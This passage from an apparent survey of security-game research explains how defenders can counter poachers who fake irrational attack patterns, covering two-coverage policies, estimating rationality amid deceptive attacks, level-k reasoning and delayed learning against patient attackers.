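The binary search picks a utility v for the defender and checks whether any coverage achieves it. If one does, the search tries a higher v. Otherwise, it tries a lower one. With payoffs between −10 and 10, eleven checks are enough to find the best utility to within 0.01.

Each check would be awkward if it had to deal with the quantal response formula directly, because every attack probability depends on the coverage of every target. But all the probabilities share the same positive denominator, so the computer can multiply it out. A coverage then passes the check if

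Σᵢ e^(λuᵢ)(Uᵢ − v) ≥ 0 and Σᵢ e^(λuᵢ)(uᵢ − r) ≥ 0

The left-hand condition means that the defender gets at least v, and the right-hand one means that the attacker gets at least r. Each term in these sums now depends on the coverage of only one target.

The computer can therefore approximate each term's curve, over coverages from 0 to 1, with short, connected line segments. This turns the check into a mixed-integer linear program, in which whole-number variables ensure that coverage fills the segments in order. Using more segments makes the answer more accurate but the program larger.

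For a known λ, Yang, Ordonez and Tambe also give a change of variables that leaves each check with a single optimum, so the computer doesn't need to approximate the curves. This doesn't work for deceptive attackers, because the condition on the attacker's utility can create local optima again after the change of variables.

### How the policy performed in random games

Nguyen and colleagues tested the policy on the same random games they had used to measure the loss from deception. These games had one or two guards for every five targets. When they varied the number of targets, each data point covered 20 games at each of five covariance levels, from 0 to −0.8. They limited λ to 10 because higher values make the exponentials in the formula too large for the computer.

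The policy greatly raised the defender's utility compared with taking the attacks at face value, and removed much of the attacker's gain from deception. Both effects held regardless of the number of targets.

The policy also led the attacker to imitate a higher λ, on average close to the limit of 10 at every covariance level, whereas imitating a low λ often benefited the attacker against a defender who took the attack data at face value. In most of these games, the defender therefore seems to do best by rewarding rational behaviour, as in the random-attack game. Because the average was slightly below the limit, a lower λ may still suit both sides in some games.

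With 100 targets, computing the policy took about 25 minutes. Giving the whole problem to a general-purpose solver in a more direct formulation took more than four hours for a single game with 20 targets. A 25-minute wait hardly matters when a park plans its patrols a season at a time.

### When the defender learns a slightly different λ

So far we have assumed that the defender learns exactly the λ that the attacker imitates. This is unlikely in a real park, where rangers never find all the snares. In *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response*, Nguyen and Yadav (2022) let the learned λ differ from the imitated one by up to δ in either direction. Both sides know δ, but the attacker doesn't know which λ the defender will learn. It therefore cautiously judges each lie by the worst coverage it could face as a result.

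Nguyen and Yadav first ask whether the attacker still gains from deceiving a face-value defender. To find the attacker's best lie, they restrict the learned λ to a grid of values. In their illustration, the defender can learn 0, 0.9, 1.7 or 2.3, and δ is 0.5. An attacker who imitates a λ between 0.5 and 1.2 knows that the defender will learn 0.9. Since the coverage is the same across this range, the attacker prefers the highest λ in it. If the attacker imitates a λ between 1.2 and 1.4, the defender might learn 0.9 or 1.7, and the attacker has to assume the worse of the two.

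The attacker therefore only has to compare the top ends of such ranges, six in the illustration. The number of ranges grows in proportion to the number of grid values, so the calculation stays manageable on a fine grid. Nguyen and Yadav prove that a fine enough grid brings the attacker as close as desired to its best possible worst case. The attacker can save time by starting with a coarse grid and refining it only around the current best lie.

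In random games, an attacker who knew exactly what the defender would learn got 61% more utility from deception than from honesty. With δ = 0.25, a deceptive attacker got only 4% less utility than one with exact knowledge. Larger values of δ reduced the utility further, roughly linearly. Missing some of the snares therefore protects the defender a little, but the defender still clearly needs a response policy.

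### Why two coverages are enough

Nguyen and Yadav prove that a defender who isn't sure which λ the attacker is imitating needs a simpler policy than one who is sure. An optimal policy then needs at most two coverages, whatever else the defender knows about how the learned λ relates to the imitated one.

Write U(c, λ) and u(c, λ) for the defender's and attacker's average utilities when the defender plays coverage c and the attacker imitates λ. Let λmax be the highest λ the attacker can imitate. Among all coverages, one hurts an attacker at λmax the most, and r is now the utility it leaves the attacker:

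r = minimum over c of u(c, λmax)

The defender looks for the coverage c\* and the value λ\* that solve

maximise U(c, λ), subject to u(c, λ) ≥ r and 0 ≤ λ ≤ λmax

If λ\* is below λmax, the defender plays c\* when it learns a λ of at most λ\* + δ. When it learns a higher λ, it plays the coverage that hurts the attacker most at λmax. If λ\* equals λmax, the defender plays c\* whatever λ it learns.

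No other policy can do better. The attacker can get at least r under any policy by imitating λmax, because no coverage can push its payoff there below r. A cautious attacker will therefore imitate a different λ only if that also gets it at least r under every coverage the defender might play. These coverages all meet the condition in the maximisation problem, so none of them can give the defender more than U(c\*, λ\*).

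This is also why extra information doesn't help. The defender could use it to learn which of the possible coverages it is more likely to play, but none of them is better than c\*.

The two-coverage policy leads the attacker to imitate λ\*. If the attacker does so, the defender can't learn a value above λ\* + δ, so the attacker is sure to face c\*. If it imitated a lower λ, it would face the same coverage but choose its targets less well. If it imitated a higher λ, it would risk facing the coverage most harmful to it, which leaves it with at most r.

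The argument also applies when the defender learns λ exactly. The 2020 method calculates a separate harmful coverage for each interval, but the coverage that is worst for the attacker at λmax is enough for every interval. It gives the attacker at most r at λmax, and less at any lower λ.

### An example in which the defender wants random attacks

Nguyen and Yadav illustrate the theorem with one guard and three targets.

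| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, failed attack | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Defender, successful attack | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Attacker, successful attack | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attacker, failed attack | −3 | −2 | −3 |

The attacker can imitate any λ up to 3, and δ is 0.25. The solution has λ\* = 0 and c\* = (0, 1, 0), so the defender wants the attacker to choose at random while the guard stays at target 2. The policy is

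- if the learned λ is at most 0.25, always guard target 2;
- if it is higher, cover the three targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.20 and 0.46.

An attacker who imitates λ = 0 hits each target a third of the time and gets an average payoff of (2 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1. If it imitates any higher λ, the defender may learn a λ above 0.25 and switch to the harmful coverage, under which the attacker gets at most 0.33. The cautious attacker therefore chooses its target at random.

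The defender averages (−1 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2/3 under this policy. In the SSE, the defender would cover the targets with probabilities 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9, and the attacker would attack target 3. The defender would get 4/9 and the attacker 1/3. Both sides are therefore better off when the attacker behaves randomly. The attacker wastes a third of its attacks on the guarded target, and in return the defender leaves the other two open.

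This arrangement depends on the attacker continuing to waste those attacks. Once the defender has settled on guarding target 2, the attacker could attack target 3 every time and get a payoff of 3. The defender would then get 0, less than the 0.17 that its maximin strategy guarantees.

Carrying out its threat would also hurt the defender. If the attacker imitated λ = 3 and the defender played the harmful coverage, the defender would get about −0.30, whereas its best reply would give it about 0.28. An attacker who doubts that the defender would accept the lower payoff has a reason to imitate a higher λ.

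Even if the attacker believes the threat, the threat works only if the attacker is as cautious as the model assumes. Suppose the attacker imitates λ = 0.1 and thinks the learned value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.35. The defender then has about a 71% chance of learning 0.25 or less and guarding target 2. The attacker would average about 1.11, slightly more than the 1 it gets from attacking at random, and the defender would average only about 0.21. The theorem allows for any private information the defender has, but not for an attacker willing to take a chance.

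These problems are all less serious when λ\* equals λmax. The defender then plays the same coverage throughout, so it makes no threat and the attacker has no reason to gamble on what the defender will learn. If λmax is high, the attacker is already choosing almost rationally and would gain little if it stopped faking.

### How the two-coverage policy performed

Nguyen and Yadav tested the policy in random games with λ limited to 5, averaging each data point over 50 games. The defender gained significantly from allowing for deception, and the attacker lost much of its advantage. As in the 2020 experiments, deception mattered less when the two sides' interests were more directly opposed.

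The new policy was also much faster to compute. For games with 100 targets, it took 13 seconds, while computing the attacker's best lie against a defender who takes the data at face value took about 5 minutes. Finding the policy requires solving one non-linear program instead of a long series of mixed-integer ones. However, this program can have local optima, and Nguyen and Yadav solve it with general-purpose software, so they may not always find the best policy. The slower 2020 method is also approximate, but the defender can reduce its error by using more segments.

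In experiments with 60 targets, the attacker's utility against the two-coverage policy fell as λmax rose, so having more lies to choose from made the attacker worse off. If the attacker can convincingly act as a rational player, the defender can require it to act like one. An attacker who could prove that it would never behave more rationally than, say, λ = 1 would do better, because the defender would have to protect against its mistakes. Nguyen and Yadav conclude that the attacker can benefit from committing to a narrower range of lies, though it isn't obvious how a poacher would make such a commitment believable.

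### When the policy guarantees the SSE utility

Nguyen and Yadav show that the two-coverage policy gives the defender at least its SSE utility when λmax is infinite. In the SSE, the attacker is perfectly rational and gets at least r, because no coverage can hold a rational attacker below r. The SSE is therefore one of the options in the defender's maximisation problem, so the best option gives the defender at least as much utility.

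The guarantee can fail if λmax is finite. In the random-attack game, an attacker with λ = 5 hits target 2 about 0.7% of the time when the guard is at target 1. Each of these attacks leaves the defender 110 worse off than an attack on target 1, so the defender averages about 9.3 instead of 10. With λmax = 10, the defender averages almost 10.

Even with an infinite λmax, the short proof doesn't account for the fact that a quantal-response attacker splits ties evenly instead of breaking them in the defender's favour. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) proves that the even split persists as λ goes to infinity. In the three-target example, the SSE coverage makes each target worth 1/3 to the attacker. The same coverage would give the defender about −0.15 instead of 4/9 against a quantal-response attacker, however high its λ.

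Rahman and colleagues measured this loss in a game where a defender places decoys in a network of 16 devices. Under one scoring of the network's vulnerabilities, the defender's predicted payoff at the SSE was −76.9, but the defender got about −77.4 against attackers who split ties. Under an older scoring, the predicted payoff was −63.1 and the defender got about −80. The size of the loss depends on how much the tied targets differ in importance to the defender.

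The defender can avoid most of this loss by choosing a slightly different coverage. Rahman and colleagues prove that the defender's best utility against a quantal-response attacker approaches the SSE utility as λ grows, provided that the defender can make the intended target strictly best for the attacker while giving up arbitrarily little utility. The defender can usually do this when guards have no fixed schedules. With that adjustment, Nguyen and Yadav's guarantee holds to within an arbitrarily small amount.

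At a finite λ, the adjustment has to be larger. To make the attacker clearly prefer one target, the defender needs to create a gap of roughly 1/λ between the attacker's utility for that target and for the others, which uses up coverage that would have been useful elsewhere. This is another reason the defender would rather face an attacker who imitates a high λ.

### Coverages that work without learning λ

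A defender worried about false values of λ could also choose a single coverage that does reasonably well across the whole range. The attacker then gains nothing by faking λ.

Rahman and colleagues computed such coverages for the 16-device network, using values of λ from 0.5 to 50. The coverage that maximises the defender's average utility across that range was practically identical to the one that maximises its worst result. The defender got −77.37 against an attacker with λ = 0.5 and −77.06 against one with λ = 50. The experiment did not include strategic faking, but an attacker who could choose its own λ would choose 50, since the coverage is fixed. The defender would therefore get within about 0.15 of the −76.92 expected under the SSE, and it would be almost as well protected if the attacker really were careless.

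In this network, even a badly wrong estimate of λ did little damage. Rahman and colleagues tried 36 combinations of assumed and true λ in each of four versions of the game. In all 144 cases, the coverage computed from the assumed λ did better than the SSE coverage. This may be largely because the best coverages for different values of λ were very similar in this network, but in the random-attack game the best coverages are at opposite extremes.

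Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Monotonic Maximin*, propose a coverage with a more general guarantee. They assume only that the attacker never hits a worse target more often than a better one. Every value of λ satisfies this condition, as do many other models of imperfect choice. The defender picks the coverage that gives the highest worst-case utility against all such attackers. An attacker can't push the defender below this guaranteed utility by imitating a different λ, because the guarantee covers every λ.

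The guarantee is stronger than that of the maximin strategy, which also protects against attackers who deliberately choose bad targets. In Jiang and colleagues' example with three targets and one guard, their coverage guarantees the defender −3.65, compared with −4.38 for maximin. With the SSE coverage, the attacker is indifferent among all three targets, and the defender gets −3.80 if the attacker splits its attacks evenly.

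The same example shows how much the defender can lose through this caution if the attacker is only pretending to be careless. Suppose the defender starts from the SSE coverage and slightly reduces the coverage of target 2, so that the attacker strictly prefers it. A rational attacker then always attacks target 2, which gives the defender about 3.5. The defender's worst case under Jiang and colleagues' condition is still only about −3.8. Playing their coverage instead would improve that worst case by about 0.15 but give up about 7 against a rational attacker. The defender doesn't face this trade-off in a zero-sum game, because Jiang and colleagues' coverage is then the maximin strategy.

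## How can the defender allow for misleading attacks mixed with genuine ones?

So far, a single attacker has produced all the data the defender uses to estimate λ. A real park usually has many poachers, and rangers who find a snare can't tell who set it, so they pool their records and fit one λ to everyone. A deceptive poacher can shift this estimate but can't control it, because most of the attacks come from other people. The defender has to estimate how careless the honest attackers are from data that include misleading attacks.

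### One deceiver among honest attackers

In *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, Nguyen and colleagues assume that all attackers have the same payoffs, which the defender knows. Most are imperfectly rational and always honest, but one is perfectly rational and willing to deceive. The defender tries several coverages in training and treats all the resulting attacks as genuine. The deceiver stops deceiving after training, so the defender can end up with less than its maximin utility.

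The ratio of deceptive to honest attacks, f, limits how many attacks the deceiver can add. If the honest attackers make 50 attacks under a training coverage and f = 0.2, the deceiver can add up to 10 on any targets, but it can't remove or redirect the 50 honest attacks.

To plan those attacks, the deceiver has to solve three nested problems. Its attacks affect the estimate of λ, the estimate determines the coverage, and the coverage determines what the deceiver can get. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm, GAMBO, starts from a placement of the attacks and improves it in small steps. At each step it calculates how fast λ changes with the attacks, how fast the coverage changes with λ, and how fast the deceiver's utility changes with the coverage. Multiplying these rates shows which attacks to move. The method works only if the defender has a single best coverage for each λ, which the researchers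 prove is the case. GAMBO can handle 200 targets in about ten minutes.

In experiments on random games with 40 targets, the deceiver typically drove the learned λ down to a very small value. Each game used five random training coverages with 50 honest attacks under each, and every data point was an average over more than 3,000 games. If the deceiver attacked honestly instead, the learned λ rose with its share of the attacks. As the deceiver's share grew from 10% to 90%, its utility rose and the defender's fell, both quickly. Extra guards helped the defender as usual but did not affect the learned λ.

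### The range of λ that a deceiver can induce

In *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021) study the same model from the defender's side. They first ask which values of λ the deceiver could make the defender learn if the honest attackers' true λ were known.

The defender estimates λ by finding the value at which the model's average utility for the attackers equals the average over the recorded attacks. The deceiver raises the recorded average most by putting all its attacks on the best target, and lowers it most by putting them all on the worst one. It can reach any average in between by dividing its attacks. Since the model's average rises with λ, the values of λ that the deceiver can induce form an interval.

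Let Nₘ be the number of honest attacks under training coverage m, and aₘ(λ) the average utility of a quantal-response attacker under that coverage. The best and worst targets there are worth bₘ and wₘ to an attacker. If the honest attackers have a true value of λ, the ends of the interval solve

Σₘ Nₘ [aₘ(λ) + f bₘ − (1 + f) aₘ(λ_high)] = 0

Σₘ Nₘ [aₘ(λ) + f wₘ − (1 + f) aₘ(λ_low)] = 0

These equations assume that the honest attacks are numerous enough to match their true probabilities.

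Suppose, for example, that the defender in the A/B game uses only one training coverage, with the guard always at A. A is then worth 0 to an attacker and B is worth 1. Honest attackers with λ = 1 attack B about 73% of the time. If they make 100 attacks and f = 0.2, the deceiver can add 20.

| Where the deceiver puts its 20 attacks | Share of all attacks on B | λ the defender learns |
|---|---|---|
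| All on A | 61% | 0.44 |
| Same proportions as the honest attackers | 73% | 1.00 |
| All on B | 78% | 1.24 |

The deceiver can move the defender's estimate anywhere from about 0.44 to 1.24. It can lower the estimate further than it can raise it, because most of the honest attacks are already on B.

Both groups of researchers found that the defender did worst when the honest attackers' λ was close to zero, and both suggest that such attackers have less influence on what the defender learns. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the interval in the A/B case, where the deceiver can shift the recorded average by the same amount whatever the honest λ is, and the interval is narrower at λ = 0 (−0.34 to 0.34) than at λ = 1. A more likely reason is that the estimate is already low, so a deceiver who wants a low estimate has to do very little.

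### Working back from the learned value

The defender faces the reverse problem, because it knows the learned λ and wants the true one. In the A/B case, a learned value of 1 is compatible with any true value from about 0.74 to 1.97. The true value is 0.74 if the rational attacker put all its attacks on B, as it would if it were honest, and 1.97 if it put them all on A to make everyone look careless.

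The range widens quickly as f increases. When the rational attacker makes more than about 27% of attacks, a learned value of 1 is compatible even with perfectly rational honest attackers. Above about 46%, it is also compatible with attackers who choose at random, so the defender can no longer learn anything about λ from the data.

Butler and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the deceiver chooses the best available lie. In the A/B game, a face-value defender covers A with a probability of about 0.63 when it learns a low λ and closer to 0.75 when it learns a very high one. The deceiver wants to attack A after training, so it pushes the estimate as low as it can. If the defender learns a λ of 1, the deceiver must have pushed the estimate down from 1.97, which is then the only value left in the range.

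The range doesn't always shrink this much. Suppose that in another game the deceiver most wanted the defender to learn a value of exactly 1. It could achieve this for any true value between 0.74 and 1.97, so learning 1 wouldn't narrow the range at all. In general, Butler and colleagues prove that the deceiver's best achievable λ never falls as the honest attackers' λ rises. The true values that lead to a given estimate therefore also form an interval, which can be as small as a single point or as large as the full compatible range.

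The narrower range is reliable only if the assumption behind it is true. If the rational attacker in the A/B game were honest, the defender would conclude that the others have λ = 1.97 when the true value is 0.74.

### Finding the range by binary search

Butler and colleagues find the two ends of the interval with a pair of binary searches called RaBiS. The defender starts with a range from 0 to a very large number and tries the midpoint r. It assumes that the honest attackers have λ = r, works out the deceiver's best manipulation in that case, and compares the resulting estimate with its actual estimate.

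To find the upper end, the defender moves up if the simulated estimate is no higher than the real one, and down otherwise. To find the lower end, it moves down if the simulated estimate is at least as high as the real one. Each search stops when the remaining range is narrow enough.

The defender must solve the deceiver's three nested problems for every trial value. Narrowing a range of 0 to 10 to a width of 0.01 takes ten trials, so the two searches would require solving the nested problems 20 times. The defender also has to reach the same solution as the deceiver. GAMBO improves its answer step by step and can stop at a manipulation that is only locally the best, so a real deceiver may have found a different one.

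### When there are only a few honest attacks

In the A/B case with λ = 1, an estimate from 50 honest attacks would typically be off by about 0.3 through chance alone.

Chance can also send the binary search in the wrong direction. If the defender simulated a new random set of honest attacks for each trial value, a higher λ might sometimes produce a lower estimate. Butler and colleagues avoid this by drawing the random numbers once and reusing them for every trial value.

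The defender orders the targets from worst to best for the attacker and divides the interval from 0 to 1 among them, giving each target a stretch as long as its attack probability. Each random number between 0 and 1 stands for an attack on the target whose stretch it falls in. In the A/B case, A's stretch runs from 0 to 0.27 when λ = 1 and from 0 to 0.12 when λ = 2, so a random number of 0.2 gives an attack on A at λ = 1 and on B at λ = 2. Raising λ can only move an attack to a better target for the attacker, so the average utility never falls, and all the results for large samples still hold for this set of random numbers.

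The defender doesn't know which random numbers produced the real attacks, so Butler and colleagues run the search with ten sets of random numbers and take the smallest interval that contains all ten results. This makes the estimate more cautious, but the true λ may still fall outside the interval.

They also needed two practical adjustments. The search treats estimates as equal if they are within a small tolerance of each other, since whole numbers of attacks rarely give an exact match. They also rejected samples of honest attacks that were too far from the expected ones, using the threshold that worked best of several they tried. A defender can screen simulated samples this way, but must accept whatever attacks really happened.

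### Planning for both kinds of attacker

Once the defender has a range for the honest attackers' λ, it needs a coverage that works against them and against the deceiver, who will now attack its favourite target. Butler and colleagues take each target j in turn as that favourite and solve

maximise f Uⱼ + W

subject to

- uⱼ ≥ uᵢ for every target i;
- W ≤ Σᵢ qᵢUᵢ for every λ on a grid that covers the range;
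- the usual limits on coverage.

W is the defender's utility against the honest attackers at the worst λ in the range, and f gives the deceiver its proper weight. The first condition ensures that a rational attacker would choose target j. The defender solves one such program for each target and keeps the best coverage. In a zero-sum game, the defender only has to consider the highest λ in the range, because a more rational attacker is always worse for the defender.

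Suppose the defender has learned λ = 1 in the A/B game, with f = 0.2. The next table shows the defender's average loss per attack at the two ends of the compatible range.

| What the defender plans for | Coverage of A | Loss if the rational attacker was honest (λ = 0.74) | Loss if it pushed the estimate down (λ = 1.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, no rational attacker | 0.63 | 0.460 | 0.431 |
| λ = 1 and a rational attacker | 0.68 | 0.455 | 0.429 |
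| Any λ from 0.74 to 1.97 and a rational attacker | 0.69 | 0.454 | 0.432 |
| λ = 1.97 and a rational attacker | 0.66 | 0.456 | 0.428 |

The differences are small because the best coverages in this game are close together. Narrowing the range helps because a defender who plans for the full range does slightly worse against a successful deceiver than one who ignores deception. Adding a rational attacker to the plan, without correcting λ, brings most of the benefit.

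### How the correction performed

Butler and colleagues tested the whole method on random games, mostly with 20 targets and one guard for every five targets. As in the earlier experiments, the defender had five training coverages with 50 honest attacks under each. Each data point is an average over at least 200 games.

As the deceiver's share of the attacks grew, the defender's utility fell much more gradually with the correction than without it, when the fall was steep. When the deceiver made 30% of the attacks, the correction also significantly raised the defender's utility across the values of λ tested for the honest attackers. The defender's utility rose with the honest attackers' λ and then levelled off. Games with 30 targets showed the same patterns, and the gain from the correction didn't vary notably with the number of targets.

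The deceiver lost much of its advantage when the defender used the correction. Its utility fell as its share of the attacks, f, grew, because the defender knows f and plans mainly for a rational attacker when f is high. The range for λ was widest in those cases, so the defender did better even though it knew less about the honest attackers.

That result makes it unclear how much the estimate of λ contributes. The experiments compare the full method with a defender who ignores deception, but not with the intermediate defender from the table above, who accepts the learned λ and adds a rational attacker to the plan. If that defender did nearly as well in larger games, the binary search would hardly be worth the extra computation.

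The search is by far the slowest part of the method. Its runtime grew only linearly with the number of targets, but it reached the researchers' 100-minute limit at far fewer targets than the final program could handle, which took less than ten minutes with 500 targets. The search was slowest when the deceiver made about 30% of the attacks. With a larger share, the range was wider and the search could stop sooner.

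### Where does the defender get f?

Every step of the method uses f, which the defender is assumed to know. In the thesis that includes this work, *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, Kinsey (2024) suggests that a security force might have intelligence about a clever group of adversaries and what they can do. Kinsey leaves open whether the defender could instead estimate f by comparing current data with earlier data, and what guarantees the defender could then have.

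A wrong value of f can easily put the true λ outside the range. In the A/B case, a defender who learns a λ of 1 and thinks that f is 0.1 would consider true values from 0.87 to 1.41. If f is actually 0.2 and the deceiver has pushed the estimate down, the true value is 1.97. A defender who guesses too high gets a range that is too wide. At f = 0.4, it runs from 0.50 to infinity.

Rangers also probably wouldn't know f. The model has them pool all the attacks because they can't tell one poacher's snares from another's, so they can't count how many snares a deceiver set. The ratio may also change over time. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* considers an adversary who varies how much they attack from round to round. This model's final program uses the same f as the training data, although a deceiver might well attack more once its deception has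 worked.

### How many steps ahead does the deceiver think?

The binary search also assumes that the deceiver expects the defender to take attacks at face value. A deceiver who expected the defender to correct for deception would choose its attacks differently, and the defender would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Butler and colleagues rely on evidence that people reason only a few steps ahead. They decided against looking for an equilibrium because the defender has no prior for the honest attackers' λ, and would have to work out what an equilibrium deceiver would do for each of infinitely many possible values and compare the results with the data.

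The simplest theory of this kind is the level-k model. As *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) describes it, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy model, each player replies to a mixture of all lower levels.

In Butler and colleagues' version, a level-1 attacker is honest and a level-1 defender takes the attacks at face value. A level-2 attacker deceives because it expects a level-1 defender. Butler and colleagues' defender is also at level 2 and allows for attackers up to that level. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) explains the usual convention, in which players don't expect others to reach their own level. By that convention, this defender would be at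 level 3. For a defender who plans with a computer, the label matters little compared with whether attackers stop at level 2.

Experiments suggest that most people reason only a few steps ahead. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analysed 13,863 choices in 142 games from ten earlier studies. They note that the best-fitting models of such data tend to include a large proportion of level-0 players. *General Social Agents* (2025) cites an estimate by Colin Camerer and colleagues that people take an average of 1.5 steps, with level 1 the most common and about 90% of players between levels 0 and 3.

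But these averages describe everyone, and the defender needs to know about people who deceive. With an average of 1.5 steps, the cognitive hierarchy model puts about 25% of players at level 2 and 19% above it. So among players who think far enough ahead to deceive a defender who takes attacks at face value, more than two in five would also expect the defender to correct for deception. The appeal to limited reasoning is even weaker in the partial deception model, because its deceiver is perfectly rational and can solve three nested optimisation problems.

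The evidence also comes from games that people play once, with both sides choosing at the same time, whereas a poacher who works in the same park for years has much longer to learn how the rangers respond. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated Games* (2026) extends the theory to repeated play by giving each player beliefs about the other's whole strategy instead of a single choice, but this doesn't show which level a particular poacher has reached.

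A deceptive attacker can gain without predicting the defender exactly. In a repeated version of the problem with 12 targets and four rounds, Nguyen and Sinha found that an attacker who knew which behavioural model the defender was fitting averaged 1.03 per round. An attacker who planned for the wrong model still averaged 0.41 or 0.20, depending on which model the defender used. An honest attacker averaged 0.03. The attacker who plans for the wrong model therefore still does damage, but its attacks would not match those assumed in the binary search.

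A defender who doubts that it can predict the deceiver could use the full compatible range instead. With enough honest attacks, and as long as f is not too low, that range holds however many steps ahead the deceiver thinks, even if the deceiver makes mistakes. It also takes far less computation, because the defender only has to solve the two interval equations for the true λ, not the deceiver's problem. In the A/B game, a defender who plans for the full range loses at most 0.004 more per attack than one who plans for the correct λ. Butler and colleagues tested only the narrower range, so it isn't clear how much more a defender using the full range would lose in larger games.

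## Can a defender keep learning from an attacker who looks ahead?

The equilibrium program described earlier can handle only a few rounds, but a defender may face the same attacker for hundreds. Over that many rounds, the attacker can pass over good targets now to get lighter protection later. The same problem arises in pricing, where a well-known theorem implies that a learner may gain nothing from its data.

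### Why a seller can't profit from a patient buyer's decisions

In the pricing problem, a seller offers the same item to the same buyer in each of T rounds. The buyer's value for the item never changes, and the seller knows only how likely each value is. The seller announces a rule that bases each price on the buyer's earlier decisions. If the buyer is as patient as the seller, no such rule earns more on average than charging the best single-round price in every round. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues call this the No Learning Theorem in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025).

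In one of their examples, the buyer's value is 8, 35 or 96, each equally likely. The best fixed price is 96, which earns an average of 32 per round because only a buyer with a value of 96 accepts it. If buyers refused only prices above their value, the seller could infer from a refusal that the value is 8 or 35, and would want to drop the price to 35. But a buyer with a value of 96 who anticipates this gains 61 by refusing once and then buying at 35, and nothing by buying at 96. It therefore refuses too, so the seller learns nothing from the refusal.

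The seller could pay this buyer to reveal itself. To make the buyer purchase in each of two rounds, the seller has to leave it at least 61 better off, so the seller can charge no more than 131 in total. If the seller also sells to the middle buyer at 35 in the second round, it averages (131 + 35)/3, or about 55, over the two rounds, which is less than the 64 it would average by charging 96 in both.

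The general proof turns any pricing rule into a single sale. The seller asks for the buyer's value, works out how a buyer with that value would respond over all T rounds, picks one round at random, and carries out its outcome. The buyer has no reason to lie, because the simulated responses are the best ones for its true value. The sale earns the same on average as the pricing rule does per round. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no method for a single sale to one buyer earns more on average than the best fixed price, so no pricing rule can earn more than that per round.

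An attacker who hits B when A is better is acting like a buyer who refuses a good price. According to Albert and colleagues, researchers responded to the theorem by studying less strategic opponents. Most work on learning in Stackelberg games still assumes that the follower cares only about the current round. Personnat, Lin and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for security games in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), and *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) makes it too. Both models draw new follower types in every round, which fits a stream of different attackers better than one gang that returns for years.

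### Waiting before using the data

A defender can reduce the reward for lying by reacting slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* assumes that the attacker values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. The discount factor γ is below 1, either because the attacker is impatient or because it may not be around for the next round. If the defender waits D rounds before it lets an attack affect its coverage, all the later influence of that attack is worth at most

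γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

times the most the attacker could gain in a single round. With γ = 0.9, this is about 1.2 for a delay of 20 rounds and 0.05 for a delay of 50. The attacker will never give up more than this amount to mislead the defender, so its attacks are close to honest.

In the A/B game, the attacker can gain at most 3 in a round, so with a delay of 50 rounds, an attack's later influence is worth at most 0.15. When A's coverage c is below 3/4, the attacker loses 3 − 4c by attacking B instead of A, which is worthwhile only if c is above about 0.71. When c is above 3/4, the attacker would likewise pretend to prefer A only if c is below about 0.79. The defender's search therefore ends close to the true tipping point of 0.75. If the defender reacted at once, an attacker who cares enough about the future could pull the result down to 0.50. A delay of 20 rounds gives no guarantee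 here, because the limit on the value of later influence is then 3.6, which is more than the attacker could lose in any round.

Researchers compare learning methods by their regret, the total payoff a learner misses over T rounds by not having played the best fixed strategy from the start. In the delay paper, that strategy is the SSE coverage, and the comparison assumes the attacker would have responded to it honestly. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round approaches zero.

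Clinch, the paper's algorithm for security games, uses a property of the SSE. The coverage that is best for the defender also leaves the attacker worst off, as long as the defender wastes no coverage on targets the attacker doesn't want. Every attack therefore sets a minimum for the best coverage of the attacked target. Suppose the attacker in the A/B game hits A when A has a coverage of 0.6. A is then its best target and is worth 1.2 to it. The best coverage can't leave the attacker with more than 1.2, so it must cover A with at least 0.6.

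Clinch keeps such a minimum for every target. It tries a coverage in the middle of the remaining possibilities, and when the attacker hits a target, it raises that target's minimum to just below the coverage the target had. The small gap allows for replies that are only nearly optimal. At the end, the algorithm removes wasted coverage and slightly lowers the coverage of the target the defender wants the attacker to choose.

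Waiting after each trial would be expensive if the defender played a poor coverage in the meantime. A batched version of Clinch plays the best coverage found so far while it waits. It also works in phases, each of which halves the permitted error, so the early phases need shorter waits. Ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of the order of

n (log T + 1/(1 − γ))

for n targets. If the defender doesn't know γ, it can run several searches side by side with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. The attacker may mislead the searches with short delays, so the defender relies on the longer ones and uses a shorter one only where its result is compatible with theirs. The regret is then larger by a factor of about log T.

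The same approach works in other Stackelberg games, including pricing. The seller's regret is only on the order of log T, plus a term that depends on γ, when the buyer has a fixed value but discounts the future. The No Learning Theorem therefore depends on the buyer being as patient as the seller.

Albert and colleagues object that assuming a less patient attacker avoids the hard case. The necessary delay does grow quickly with patience. To limit an attack's influence to 0.05 times the largest gain, the defender has to wait about 50 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 760 at γ = 0.99. Even 50 rounds is a long time for a park that changes its patrols once a month, because the defender would be acting on attacks more than four years old, and poaching records go out of date after about three years.

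The defender also has to leave fresh data unused, even when it is tempted to act on them. The delay paper imagines a third party who withholds the data from the defender. Without a third party, the attacker has to trust the defender not to use them.

### Attackers with a limited capacity to mislead

A patient attacker may still be unable to lie very much. In the incentive game described earlier, Güçlü and colleagues limit the follower's lying with a manipulation budget. The game shows how a limit on lying also limits the learner's loss, although it isn't a security game.

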